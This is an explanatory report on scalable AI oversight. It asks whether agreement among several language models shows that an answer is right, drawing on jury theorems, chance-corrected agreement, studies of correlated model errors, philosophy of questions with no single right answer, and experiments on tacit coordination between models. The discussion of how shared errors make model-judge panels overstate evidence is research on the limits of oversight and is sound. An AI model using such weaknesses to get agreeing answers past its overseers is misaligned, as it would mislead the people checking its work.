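# Questions with no single right answer, and what agreement among AI models shows about them

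## The argument from agreement and its assumption of one right answer

The argument from agreement concerns AI systems whose answers nobody can easily check. An overseer, meaning a person or system that judges or trains an AI model, asks several models the same question. If they give the same answer, the overseer takes this as evidence that the answer is right, and may act on it or reward the models for it in training. This report calls this use of agreement the agreement signal. It assumes that a question has many wrong answers but only one right one, so two models are unlikely to give the same wrong answer.

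But some questions have no single right answer. Some are settled by convention or an arbitrary pick. Others are about what is good or fair, can be read in several ways, or can't be decided from the available evidence. Models can agree on these questions too, and an overseer who only counts answers can't distinguish that from agreement on a question with one right answer.

### Why an overseer would count answers

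Checking a model's answer is easy when a program can run the code or go through the proof line by line. Other answers need a human expert, and for some problems there may be none. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) predicts that future models will work on problems too technical, or spread over too many fields, for any one person to verify in full. An overseer then has no answer key to score the models against, but other models are cheap to run and always available.

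The practice began with a single model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a method that samples many chains of reasoning from one model and keeps the answer most of them reach. The paper appealed to the ordinary experience of becoming more confident in an answer when several ways of thinking lead to it. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) explains the method in nearly the same way but adds the condition that the problem has a unique correct answer.

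With several models, the overseer has more options, including two that need no answer key. One is to have a panel of models vote on which of two responses is better, and to keep the verdict only if enough of them agree. The other, from *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), has a second model read the first model's answer and compute the probability of each piece of the text. A low probability counts as disagreement, and so as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

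The Marquis de Condorcet proved a version of this idea in 1785, in a theorem about juries that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states in modern form. Suppose each voter chooses between two alternatives, is right with the same probability above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. Then the chance that the majority is right grows with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

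### The premises, and a case with two models

Applied to AI models, the argument needs three premises:

1. The question has exactly one right answer.
2. Wrong answers are many, and the models' errors scatter over them.
3. The models err independently of one another.

These premises imply that models which give the same answer are probably right, provided they are not too bad at the task. The first premise, that each question has one right answer, looks so harmless that people seldom write it down.

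How strong is the conclusion? Take two models, each of which answers correctly with probability p. A model that errs picks one of k wrong answers, all equally likely, whatever the other model does. Both models are right with probability p². Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and in that case they match one time in k, so they agree on a wrong answer with probability (1 − p)²/k. The share of agreements that are right is therefore

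p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/k).

Let p = 0.6 and k = 9. The models agree on the right answer in 36% of cases and on a wrong one in 1.8%. In the remaining 62% they disagree, and the overseer learns little. But when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time, so the overseer can use two mediocre models to identify a set of very reliable answers without checking any of them. If a third model of the same kind also agrees, the answer is right more than 99% of the time.

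Much of this strength comes from errors being spread over many wrong options. With three wrong options instead of nine, as in an ordinary multiple-choice test, the two models are right in 87% of their agreements. On a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong option, the figure drops to 69%. Agreement makes an answer more credible only if p is greater than 1/(k + 1), which is what a random guesser would score. Below that point, agreement makes an answer less credible. With nine wrong options, for example, two models that are each right 5% of the time are right in only about 2% of their agreements.

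An overseer without an answer key doesn't know p, but can observe how often the models agree. According to the formula, that rate should be p² + (1 − p)²/k. If two models agree on 38% of questions and k is 9, the only value of p that fits is 0.6. So it seems that an overseer could use agreement alone to work out both how accurate the models are and how far to trust them when they agree.

### When there is nothing to be right about

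Suppose an overseer asks the same two models many times, in different wordings, to pick a whole number from one to ten, and their answers match 38% of the time. If the overseer assumes that one of the ten options is right, they will set k at 9. The formula again gives p = 0.6 and a reliability of 95% for agreement.

But there was no right number to pick. The agreement rate is still a good measurement, and anyone who repeats the exercise with the same models should get a similar result. However, p was supposed to be the probability of answering correctly, and there is no correct answer, so neither p nor the 95% refers to anything. The arithmetic can't reveal this problem because it assumes one right answer and doesn't test that assumption.

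According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems apply only to decisions that are "correctness-apt", meaning that some fact makes them correct or incorrect, at least to a degree. The entry calls this reliance on facts about correctness the theorems' central philosophical commitment, and one that is more controversial for values and preferences than for beliefs.

The 38% match rate may still be evidence about the models, though not about numbers. Two models that each picked evenly and independently from ten numbers would match 10% of the time, so these two must lean towards the same numbers, which could be worth knowing.

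### Agreement corrected for chance

Comparing 38% with 10% is a crude version of a standard correction. Raw agreement rates mislead because respondents with similar habits agree often by luck. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions, each says yes to 80 of them, and they give the same answer on 80. That sounds like a lot. Yet two models that said yes 80% of the time at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. Chance-corrected agreement is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most that was possible beyond it:

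κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

This is Cohen's kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and less than 0 for agreement below that level. If each model had said yes to half of the questions, the same 80% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two respondents.

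Neither measure needs an answer key, so both can be used on questions without a right answer, but a high kappa doesn't show whether a question has one. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 prompts, each containing 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Nothing in a random string favours one letter over another, yet the models' choices were correlated, with kappa as high as 0.35 between some pairs. The researchers attribute this to shared biases, since there was no knowledge for the models to share.

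If both models used the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would correspond to raw agreement of about 51%. An overseer who applied the two-model formula with k = 3 would infer that each model is 69% accurate and that their agreements are right 94% of the time, even though the "questions" were strings of gibberish.

### Models that miss the same answer together

Most critics of the agreement signal have attacked a different premise, the independence of errors. In their cases a right answer exists and the models miss it together. There p still means what it did before, but the formula overstates how much agreement adds to it. An overseer can use a sample of questions with trusted answers to measure how often the models go wrong together, and so how heavily to discount their agreement. No such sample can exist for questions without a right answer. More independent models would presumably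 agree less often on those questions, but their agreement still could not be evidence of a right answer, because there is none.

Models can make the same mistakes without communicating. Jury theorists make the same point about voters, who may vote in secret but still share evidence, concepts and methods that push them toward the same answer. For language models, the obvious common causes are overlapping training data and similar training procedures.

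Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard hosted by the company HuggingFace had 349 models and 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

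In the two-model case with p = 0.6 and three wrong options, raising the chance that two wrong models choose the same wrong option from the random 33% to 60% lowers the reliability of agreement from 87% to 79%. This moderate loss understates the problem, because the calculation still assumes that whether one model is wrong has no bearing on whether the other is.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested that assumption on recent models from three companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model had to pick the better of two responses and matched the reference verdict 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges with 92% accuracy were independent, less than 1% of the verdicts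 they agreed on would be wrong. At 7.7 times the rate of joint error, about 5% would be wrong, which is not much lower than the 8% error rate of a single judge.

The same researchers express the loss as an effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this measure, the three frontier judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Another panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five smaller models with freely downloadable weights two styles of prompt. Its error correlation was 0.21, which gives an effective number of about 3.5.

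Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. To show this, they had to account for how often good models agree simply because they are right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy, for example, will both be right on 81% of questions. The researchers therefore built a measure with the same form as kappa, but with the agreement expected from two independent models of the given accuracies as its chance level, which slightly generalizes the earlier two-model calculation. They sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. The trend they found makes oversight harder, because the models whose work is hardest to check are also the ones whose agreement most needs discounting. The measure requires an answer key to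 establish the models' accuracy, so it can't be used on questions with no single right answer.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of this similarity is excessive. Two models that share nothing will still succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones. When the researchers allowed for difficulty, including how tempting each wrong option was, the excess correlation on Helm shrank sharply, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. Their second experiment showed that this adjustment can also hide shared failures. Difficulty is estimated from the models' own answers, so in a pool of only OpenAI models, the method attributed their common failures to hard questions and the correlation almost vanished. It returned as the researchers added other models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away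 any pattern of agreement. Whether agreement is "more than chance" therefore always depends on the model of chance, and this holds for kappa as well. For an overseer deciding whether to believe an answer, the dispute matters less than it may seem, because two models that give the same tempting wrong answer are just as misleading whether the fault lies in the models or the question.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well an overseer can predict correctness from agreement, using 265,000 sampled answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. It mostly measured how often a single model agreed with itself over 50 attempts, using OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family, which is now well behind the frontier. Agreement and correctness were positively correlated in every condition, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The largest model was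 the most consistent but no more accurate than the next largest. On 77% of the science questions, at least four fifths of its attempts gave the same answer, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. In a small comparison with three Claude models, the two smaller ones picked the same wrong option as gpt-4.1 about 70% of the time when both erred, roughly twice the rate expected by chance.

All of these figures depend on an answer key, and a key can assign one right answer to a question that doesn't have one. In Ding's comparison, all four models got six of the 46 science questions wrong. On one of them the key gives B and every model answered D. That may be a shared mistake, but Ding notes that some of the items appear to be ambiguous or mislabelled. The problem is larger in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), where nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence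 follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they matched the key 91% of the time. If the models had been equally accurate but independent, their unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong, so Kohli counts the shortfall as shared error. But the key was the majority vote of 100 human annotators, and a third of the items came from those on which the annotators disagreed most, in extreme cases splitting almost evenly over the three labels. If 40 people choose one label, 35 another and 25 the last, nine models that side with the 35 are scored as making nine errors. The score is the same whether they all made the same mistake or settled on one of several defensible readings.

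## Kinds of question that lack a single right answer

The annotators who disagreed about Kohli's sentence pairs may have read the sentences differently, applied different standards for what "follows", or lacked information that would have settled the matter. Each cause needs a different fix, so an overseer needs to know why a question lacks a single right answer.

### Four kinds of question and five examples

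For comparison, the factual question "Is 2^61 − 1 prime?" has a single right answer, which is yes, because only 1 and the number itself divide it evenly. That was true before anyone checked, and a society that unanimously believed otherwise would be wrong.

A *conventional question* is one that people settle by an arbitrary pick or by a practice that could just as well have been different. "Pick a number from 1 to 100" is the extreme case. An answer of 150 breaks the rules, but 37 is no better an answer than 62. A whole community settles how to spell a word or which side of the road to drive on, and in the philosopher David Lewis's account, each member keeps to the choice because the others do.

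A *normative question* is about what is good, right, fair or better, and facts alone may not settle it. An example is "Is it wrong to read a partner's messages if you suspect an affair?" Two people could know everything about a couple and still answer differently, because one cares more about privacy and the other about not being deceived. Moral realists, however, think even this question has one right answer, whatever anyone believes.

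An *ambiguous question* has several readings, each of which may have its own right answer. "How many World Cups has Germany won?" could be about men's football, women's football or both. The German men have won four (1954, 1974 and 1990 as West Germany, then 2014) and the women two (2003 and 2007). The men's total didn't change in 2026, when Spain won (PBS News, *PHOTOS*, 2026). Four, two and six are each right on one reading, but nine is wrong on all three.

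An *underdetermined question* is one that the available evidence or the stated conditions leave open between several answers. "What comes after 1, 2, 4?" could be 8, if each number is double the one before, or 7, if the steps between numbers are 1, 2, 3. Neither rule is far-fetched. The second gives the largest number of pieces into which 0, 1, 2 or 3 straight cuts can divide a pancake. In fact any number at all can come next, because the formula

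(n² − n + 2)/2 + (c − 7)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/6

gives 1, 2 and 4 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and then whatever value of c one likes for n = 4. The words of this question are clear, unlike those of the World Cup question. What is missing is the rule. Philosophers of science worry about the same problem on a larger scale, where rival theories fit all the data.

### None, several, relative or out of reach

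These four kinds differ in why a question is open. How many right answers the question has is a separate matter, and people who say that a question "has no right answer" can mean any of four things:

- No answer is right.
- Several answers are right.
- An answer is right only relative to some standard.
- One answer is right, but nobody can find out which.

Only the last of these leaves the one-right-answer premise intact.

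Questions with no right answer often rest on a false assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* uses the example "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?", which has a correct answer only because the country had exactly one president that year. If the question were about the King of the USA, every name would be wrong. The best response would be to deny the assumption. Theorists call this a corrective answer, though most of them don't count it as an answer to the question. A multiple-choice test with four names and no "none of these" option rules out that response, so models have to pick a name, and they may well pick the same one.

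Some questions have several right answers, so disagreement about them is not a sign of error. The spelling of "judgment" is an example, since dictionaries also accept "judgement". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that someone who learns of the alternative spelling has no reason to give up the first, and can accept both without contradiction. Suppose two models spell perfectly and choose between the two forms by coin flip. They will agree half the time. An overseer who thinks that one form is right and the other wrong would use the two-model formula with k = 1, get p = 0.5, and wrongly conclude that the models are guessing at the spelling.

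An overseer can sometimes restore a single right answer by asking for all of them. "Name a prime number between 10 and 20" has four right answers, but "List the primes between 10 and 20" has one. An influential theory that Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof proposed in 1984 treats every question this way. It defines the meaning of "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" as a rule that assigns one true and exhaustive answer to each possible state of the world, such as "Paul and Nina, and nobody else". The premise that there is one right answer is thus part of the definition of a question. This works well for questions like this one, but it is less clear what the exhaustive answer to "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" would be when both are coming. A more recent theory, inquisitive semantics, counts any response that resolves the issue as an answer, so a question can have several.

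Without a comparison group, neither yes nor no is the right answer to "Is he tall?", because the same man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. Once someone names the group, the question usually has a factual answer.

Napoleon had an exact number of hairs on his head when he died, but nobody will ever know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness explains that such a question is determinate and only the means of answering it are incomplete. Those means can improve. Murder inquiries used to stall when the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that twins have different fingerprints. For these questions, the probability p of answering correctly is still defined, even if no overseer can measure it. Two models that agree on the number of Napoleon's hairs might in principle be right, but p is almost certainly no higher than it would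 be for a guesser.

Mistaking a hard question for an empty one also does harm. A snake's tail begins where its ribs end, although the question of where it begins sounds like one that only an arbitrary line could settle. According to the same entry, the physicist Ernst Mach ridiculed the old riddle of whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat. Many physicists then stopped working on it, although it was a good question.

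### Can two people disagree without either being wrong?

Philosophers dispute which of the four conditions holds for questions of taste and value. Much of the modern debate goes back to Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004). A disagreement is faultless when one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In Kölbel's example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them carefully. It seems that each may hold the view she ought to hold.

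The main objection is a short argument that faultless disagreement is impossible. Either Matisse is better or he isn't. If he is, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken. The argument doesn't depend on any facts about painting, so if it works, it rules out faultless disagreement on every subject.

Realists accept the proof and say that Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody could ever find out which. On their view, the one-right-answer premise holds even for questions of taste. Kölbel objects that this erases a distinction people make all the time. Two people who count the same chairs and get different numbers assume that somebody has miscounted and count again, but people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't assume that either of them has made a mistake. A milder realism allows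 that both parties may be blameless although one believes something false. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends a version in which both follow the norm that governs belief. Kölbel finds the milder view puzzling, because it implies that someone with all the evidence and no errors of reasoning can still have a false belief about whether sardines are tasty.

The proof still works if "Matisse is better" expresses a feeling and is neither true nor false, because it doesn't depend on the word "true". It needs only the principle that if Matisse isn't better, it is a mistake to judge that he is. Anyone who thinks judgements of taste can contradict each other will find this principle hard to deny.

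Kölbel's own solution is relativism about truth. To the rule that it is a mistake to believe something untrue, he adds the words "in one's own perspective", where a perspective assigns truth or falsity to each proposition. Olivia and Felicity can then contradict each other without either breaking the rule. This doesn't make every opinion correct. Someone disgusted by anchovies can't have a perspective in which anchovies are tasty, and someone who has forgotten what an actress looked like can be plainly mistaken about her beauty. Everyone's perspective is the same on the number of chairs in a room, so when people disagree about it, someone is always wrong.

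The logician Gottlob Frege thought that if something were true only for the person who held it true, people with different opinions would not be disagreeing, because their opinions could never contradict each other. MacFarlane (2014), in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, replies that the truth of a claim like "licorice is tasty" depends on the taste of whoever is assessing it, regardless of who made it. A licorice lover and a licorice hater really disagree in the sense that they can't both be right from any single point of view. Yet each is right as assessed from their own point of view, and neither has broken the rules for making claims. MacFarlane's evidence is that people take such claims back. Someone who comes to dislike licorice will withdraw their earlier statement that it was tasty, and won't defend it as an accurate report of how it used to taste to them.

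MacFarlane nevertheless avoids the phrase "faultless disagreement" because it can mean several different things. If it means that both sides have good grounds, it is common even on objective matters, since one of two people who disagree about the age of the earth may have misleading evidence. If it means that both beliefs are true, it is impossible even for a relativist, because nobody can coherently say "I disagree with you, but what you believe is true". Relativism adds a third case, in which each side meets the norms of belief by its own standard, but no single assessor can count both beliefs as accurate.

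If this is right about taste, several models that all call a dish delicious share a standard, and whether they are right depends on who is assessing them. An overseer with the same tastes can rely on their verdict, while one with different tastes can predict their verdict on the next dish and still have no reason to order it.

The account applies less clearly to morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism reports several doubts. One is that moral views seem to have improved over time, and a relativist has trouble saying so. Another is the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood's suggestion that people who get moral principles wrong may be inexcusably irrational, whereas nobody is irrational for disliking pretzels. Moral scepticism is an older alternative. The encyclopedia's *Moral Relativism* describes it as the view that there is no moral knowledge, and distinguishes it from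 the view that moral truth is relative to a culture or society. A sceptic could agree with a realist that there is one right answer about reading a partner's messages, but hold that nobody can know it. So the same question falls under different conditions depending on who is right in moral philosophy, and an overseer can't wait until that dispute is settled.

### Sharp answers that nobody can know

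Vague questions raise a similar dispute. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, and naming a standard doesn't remove them. A man of 1.8 metres may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and if someone specifies "tall for a Frenchman", other men will be on the border. Vagueness differs from ambiguity in this way, because a speaker can settle an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended, but nobody can make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. When a man is a borderline case, everything that anyone knows about him and about the word "tall" leaves both answers open.

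*Epistemicists* hold that questions about borderline cases have right answers, although the obvious view is that they don't. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, holds that a statement about a borderline case is true or false, but that we cannot know which. On this view, there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall and an exact day on which a person stops being a child.

An old paradox gives this view force, absurd as it sounds. A person is a child at one day old, and a person who is a child at n days old is surely still a child one day later. Repeating that step leads to the conclusion that a person of 36,500 days, about a hundred years, is a child. Since the conclusion is false and the starting point true, the step must fail somewhere. In standard logic, that means there is some number n such that a person is a child at n days old and not at n + 1. Epistemicists accept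 this, which lets them keep standard logic and the ordinary principles about truth. Their rivals have to change one or the other. *Supervaluationists*, for example, say that "he is tall" is neither true nor false of a borderline man, while "he is tall or he is not" is true because it is true wherever one draws the line between tall and not tall. This requires them to give up some standard rules of inference, such as proof by contradiction.

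Wright (1995), in *The epistemic conception of vagueness*, sets epistemicists two tasks. They must make it credible that sharp cut-offs exist, and they must explain why we can't locate them, or even form a clear idea of what locating one would involve. Williamson answers the second by arguing that knowledge needs a margin for error. Anyone who correctly guessed the last day of childhood would be right by luck, because the meaning of "child" depends on how countless speakers use it, and the boundary could easily have fallen a day earlier or later. Critics doubt that there is any fact to be ignorant of. Hartry Field denies that a rational person could fear having just crossed the line into old age. An epistemicist can reply that someone who bets, for each day in turn, that it is not the first day of old age must lose one of those bets if they ever grow old.

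The dispute makes little difference to an overseer. If Williamson is right, the one-right-answer premise holds for vague questions, but it doesn't help, because p is no better than chance in the middle of the borderline region. Agreement between models that are only guessing doesn't make an answer more credible. If every model named the eighteenth birthday as the end of childhood, they would presumably be repeating a legal convention, which is useful to know but doesn't establish when childhood ends.

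### Naming the standard

A question with no single right answer can often be given one by *indexing*, which means restating the question relative to a named standard, group or reading. For example, "Which side of the road should one drive on?" has no single right answer, but the answer to "Which side do people drive on in Japan?" is the left.

After indexing, agreement can be evidence again. Suppose two models each state a country's rule correctly with probability 0.9 and err independently. By the two-model formula with one wrong option, they are right in almost 99% of the cases where they agree. Their agreement supports a claim about the convention, such as that the Japanese drive on the left, but not that driving on the left is better. The models' errors may be correlated, as on any factual question.

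The index has to be specific enough. Sweden changed from left to right in 1967 and Samoa from right to left in 2009, so a country without a date may not be enough. People in the United States drive on the right, except in the US Virgin Islands. All the example questions that lack a single answer can get one in this way:

| Question as asked | Indexed version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a number from 1 to 100 | Which number from 1 to 100 did most people pick in a given survey? | Whatever the survey found |
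| Is it wrong to read a partner's messages if you suspect an affair? | Does it break the rule "never read private messages without permission"? | Yes, if the partner hasn't given permission |
| How many World Cups has Germany won? | How many men's football World Cups has Germany won, including as West Germany? | 4 |
| What comes after 1, 2, 4? | What comes next if each number is double the one before? | 8 |

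Indexing works well for the World Cup question, since the person asking probably had one tournament in mind. It helps less with the messages question. Someone deciding whether to open a partner's phone learns little from hearing that a particular rule forbids it, because they still don't know whether to follow the rule.

Some philosophers think that ordinary moral and aesthetic claims are already implicitly indexed. Gilbert Harman and James Dreier, for example, take "that is wrong" to mean roughly "that is wrong according to the moral system I accept". If this view, called contextualism or indexical relativism, is right, stating the index only clarifies the claim. Kölbel argues that stating the index changes the subject. Suppose that on Monday someone believes both that Matisse is better and that they prefer Matisse, then changes their mind after two days of looking at pictures. They will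 now say that Monday's belief about Matisse was false and that Monday's belief about their preference was true. That would make no sense if the two beliefs had the same content.

MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, calls a related difficulty the problem of lost disagreement. If "apples are delicious" only means that they taste good to the speaker, then a person who denies it isn't contradicting anyone, any more than two people disagree when one says "My name is John" and the other says "My name is not John". Contextualists can reply that people in a conversation are talking about a shared standard. MacFarlane answers that people also disagree outside conversations. For example, an adult who no longer likes fish sticks disagrees with the ten-year-old self who called them delicious, even though the two aren't in a conversation.

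The philosopher Crispin Wright distinguishes between judging something in the light of certain standards and judging that those standards require a certain verdict. A model can make the second kind of judgement without accepting the standards, just as an atheist can correctly report what a religion forbids. An overseer who indexes a normative question to a particular standard gets this second kind of judgement from the models. It is often useful, but someone still has to choose the standard.

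### Questions that mix facts and values

The questions overseers ask models seldom belong to just one kind. A panel deciding which of two responses is better, like the judges Hossain and colleagues tested, may have to weigh accuracy against tone and length. The question "Is this code good?" is partly about whether the program runs correctly and partly about conventions of style.

Take "Is this plan safe enough?", where the plan is to let an AI agent install software updates on a hospital's computers overnight. The question has a factual part, how likely the plan is to cause an outage, and a normative part, how high a risk of an outage is acceptable. A model that answers yes or no has combined the two. Suppose three models reason as follows:

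| Model | Estimated risk of an outage | Highest risk it would accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | Safe enough |
| B | 4% | 5% | Safe enough |
| C | 1% | 0.5% | Not safe enough |

A and C give the same estimate of the risk, and B's is four times as high, but an overseer who counted only verdicts would see A and B agree and C dissent. If the hospital accepts a risk of up to 3%, the plan passes on the estimate from A and C and fails on B's. C's estimate therefore gives the hospital a better reason to go ahead than B's does, even though C voted against the plan and B voted for it.

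The overseer should therefore ask separately how large the risk is and how much risk is acceptable. If the models agree about the size of the risk, that can count as evidence, though it counts for less because models can share errors. Agreement about the acceptable level shows only what risk the models would call acceptable, and the people responsible for the hospital can set that limit themselves. If they already have a written limit of 3%, for example, the overseer can ask "Is the risk below 3%?" instead of "Is it safe enough?"

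The split also helps with vagueness. "Safe", like "seaworthy", has borderline cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness points out that someone who admits a ferry is only borderline seaworthy admits they don't know that it is seaworthy. A numerical limit removes the borderline cases. The hospital should judge the limit by whether it is simple, useful and consistent with the clear cases, since it isn't the true meaning of "safe".

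The factual part may also need clarifying. "Outage" could mean a minute without email or a night without patient records, and deciding which harms to count is a normative choice. The estimate also depends on what the estimator knows. In one of MacFarlane's examples, two research groups with different evidence reach opposite conclusions about whether an epidemic probably came from birds, and each conclusion may fit that group's evidence. Models that have seen different test logs could likewise differ about the hospital's risk. To compare their estimates, the overseer would have to give them the same logs and specify the harm and the period, for example the probability that patient records will be unavailable for more than ten minutes on the first night.

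## Arbitrary choices and matters of taste

A hospital can replace "safe enough" with a written limit, which gives the models a factual question to answer. A written limit doesn't help with "Pick a number from 1 to 100" or "Write a metaphor about time", because the person asking wants the model to choose. Any number in the range is acceptable, and so are many metaphors. Models still make the same choices much more often than chance would explain, and on some tasks more often than people do.

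### What makes a practice a convention

People agree on arbitrary matters too, and David Lewis explained how in his book *Convention* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates his account with two friends who want to eat together at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Neither minds which restaurant they choose, as long as the other is there. Game theorists call this a coordination problem because there are several ways to succeed and each person's best choice depends on what the other does. If both friends toss a coin, they will miss each other half the time.

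When a coordination problem keeps coming up, a group can settle into a regular solution. Lewis calls such a solution a convention if it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone follows it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone wants the whole group to follow it, provided that all the others, or all but one, do so.
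5. There is a rival practice, incompatible with this one, that everyone would want the whole group to follow on the same terms.

These facts must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions.

The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. Eating and sleeping aren't conventions, even though everybody does them, because there is no alternative. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would have worked as well if everyone had done that. So the number of people who follow a convention is not evidence that it is better than the alternative.

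People who follow a convention may not know that an alternative exists. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Burge argues that the language is still conventional, because the members could have learned a different one with similar effort and used it for the same purposes. So respondents can all sincerely give the same answer, and be certain that no other is possible, even when the answer is a historical accident.

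### Focal points

To find out how people manage without an existing convention, the economist Thomas Schelling asked them when and where in New York City they would go to meet a friend on a given day if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Three o'clock at the public library would have worked as well if both friends had thought of it, but noon and Grand Central stand out. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point.

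Focal points can help people make the same choice even when they would be unlikely to match by chance. If two people each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match, just 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win. Yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100, as Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*.

Lewis used focal points to explain how conventions begin and why they last. A group first hits on some solution by chance, by agreement or because it stands out, and each success makes it stand out more the next time. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that standing out does not by itself give anyone a reason to choose an option. A person also has to expect that others will choose it. This distinction matters when the respondents are language models, which might favour an option regardless of what others will do.

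### Whether matching models follow a convention

Suppose a user asks two models, in separate conversations, to pick a number from 1 to 100, and both answer 37. The models share a tendency rather than a convention in Lewis's sense, because neither has any information about the other, neither benefits from the match, and they have no problem to solve together.

The same goes for one model that answers 37 in a thousand separate conversations. *Convention for One* argues that a single person can have conventions with past and future selves. In one of its examples, Kate sometimes takes her morning pill during the night and can't remember afterwards whether she took it, so she starts tipping the bottle over as a signal to herself. The signal is arbitrary, because an upright bottle could have meant the same thing. It also solves a coordination problem between Kate at night and Kate in the morning.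 The model has no such problem, since it gains nothing by repeating its answer, and in a new conversation it usually has no record of the old ones.

Ruth Millikan defines convention more permissively, as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce largely because of precedent. Children learn from their parents to loosen a stuck jar lid in hot water, but they keep doing it because it works, so it isn't a convention. Millikan's definition doesn't require people to want to coordinate or to reason about others, so it fits language models much better. Training on human text leads a model to reproduce patterns in that text, and if people had written 62 wherever they wrote 37, the model would presumably output 62.

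Experiments can help to show whether models give the same answer because they are trying to match or only because they share a habit. If they are trying to match, they should do so more often when matching is rewarded. Otherwise, the reward should make little difference.

### Picking, guessing and coordinating

Aharon and colleagues compared models with people on 28 questions of this kind. The human answers came from an earlier study by Nicholas Bardsley and others, who put 14 questions to people in Amsterdam and 14 to people in Nottingham, with around 50 participants. Each question was a short list, for example Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. There were three instructions:

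- *Pick*: choose any option.
- *Guess*: name the option that a partner has chosen.
- *Coordinate*: choose the same option as a partner, who is trying to do the same.

The researchers gave the same lists and instructions to more than 20 models and told each one that its partner was another language model. Their main results cover seven models with freely downloadable weights: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two gpt-oss models from OpenAI. All seven are well behind today's best models.

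They measured matching with the coordination index, which is the probability that two respondents drawn at random from the group chose the same option. If n people respond and m_j of them choose option j, the index is

CI = Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose ten respondents split 6, 2, 1 and 1 over four options. The group of six contains 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs that agree, the group of two contains 2 × 1 = 2, and the other two respondents match no one. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs in all, so the index is 32/90, or about 0.36. Uniform random choice among four options would give 0.25. To compare questions with different numbers of options, the researchers multiply the index by the number of options. This normalised index is 1 for uniform random choice and 1.42 for the ten respondents.

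Averaged over the questions in each city, the normalised scores were:

| City and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

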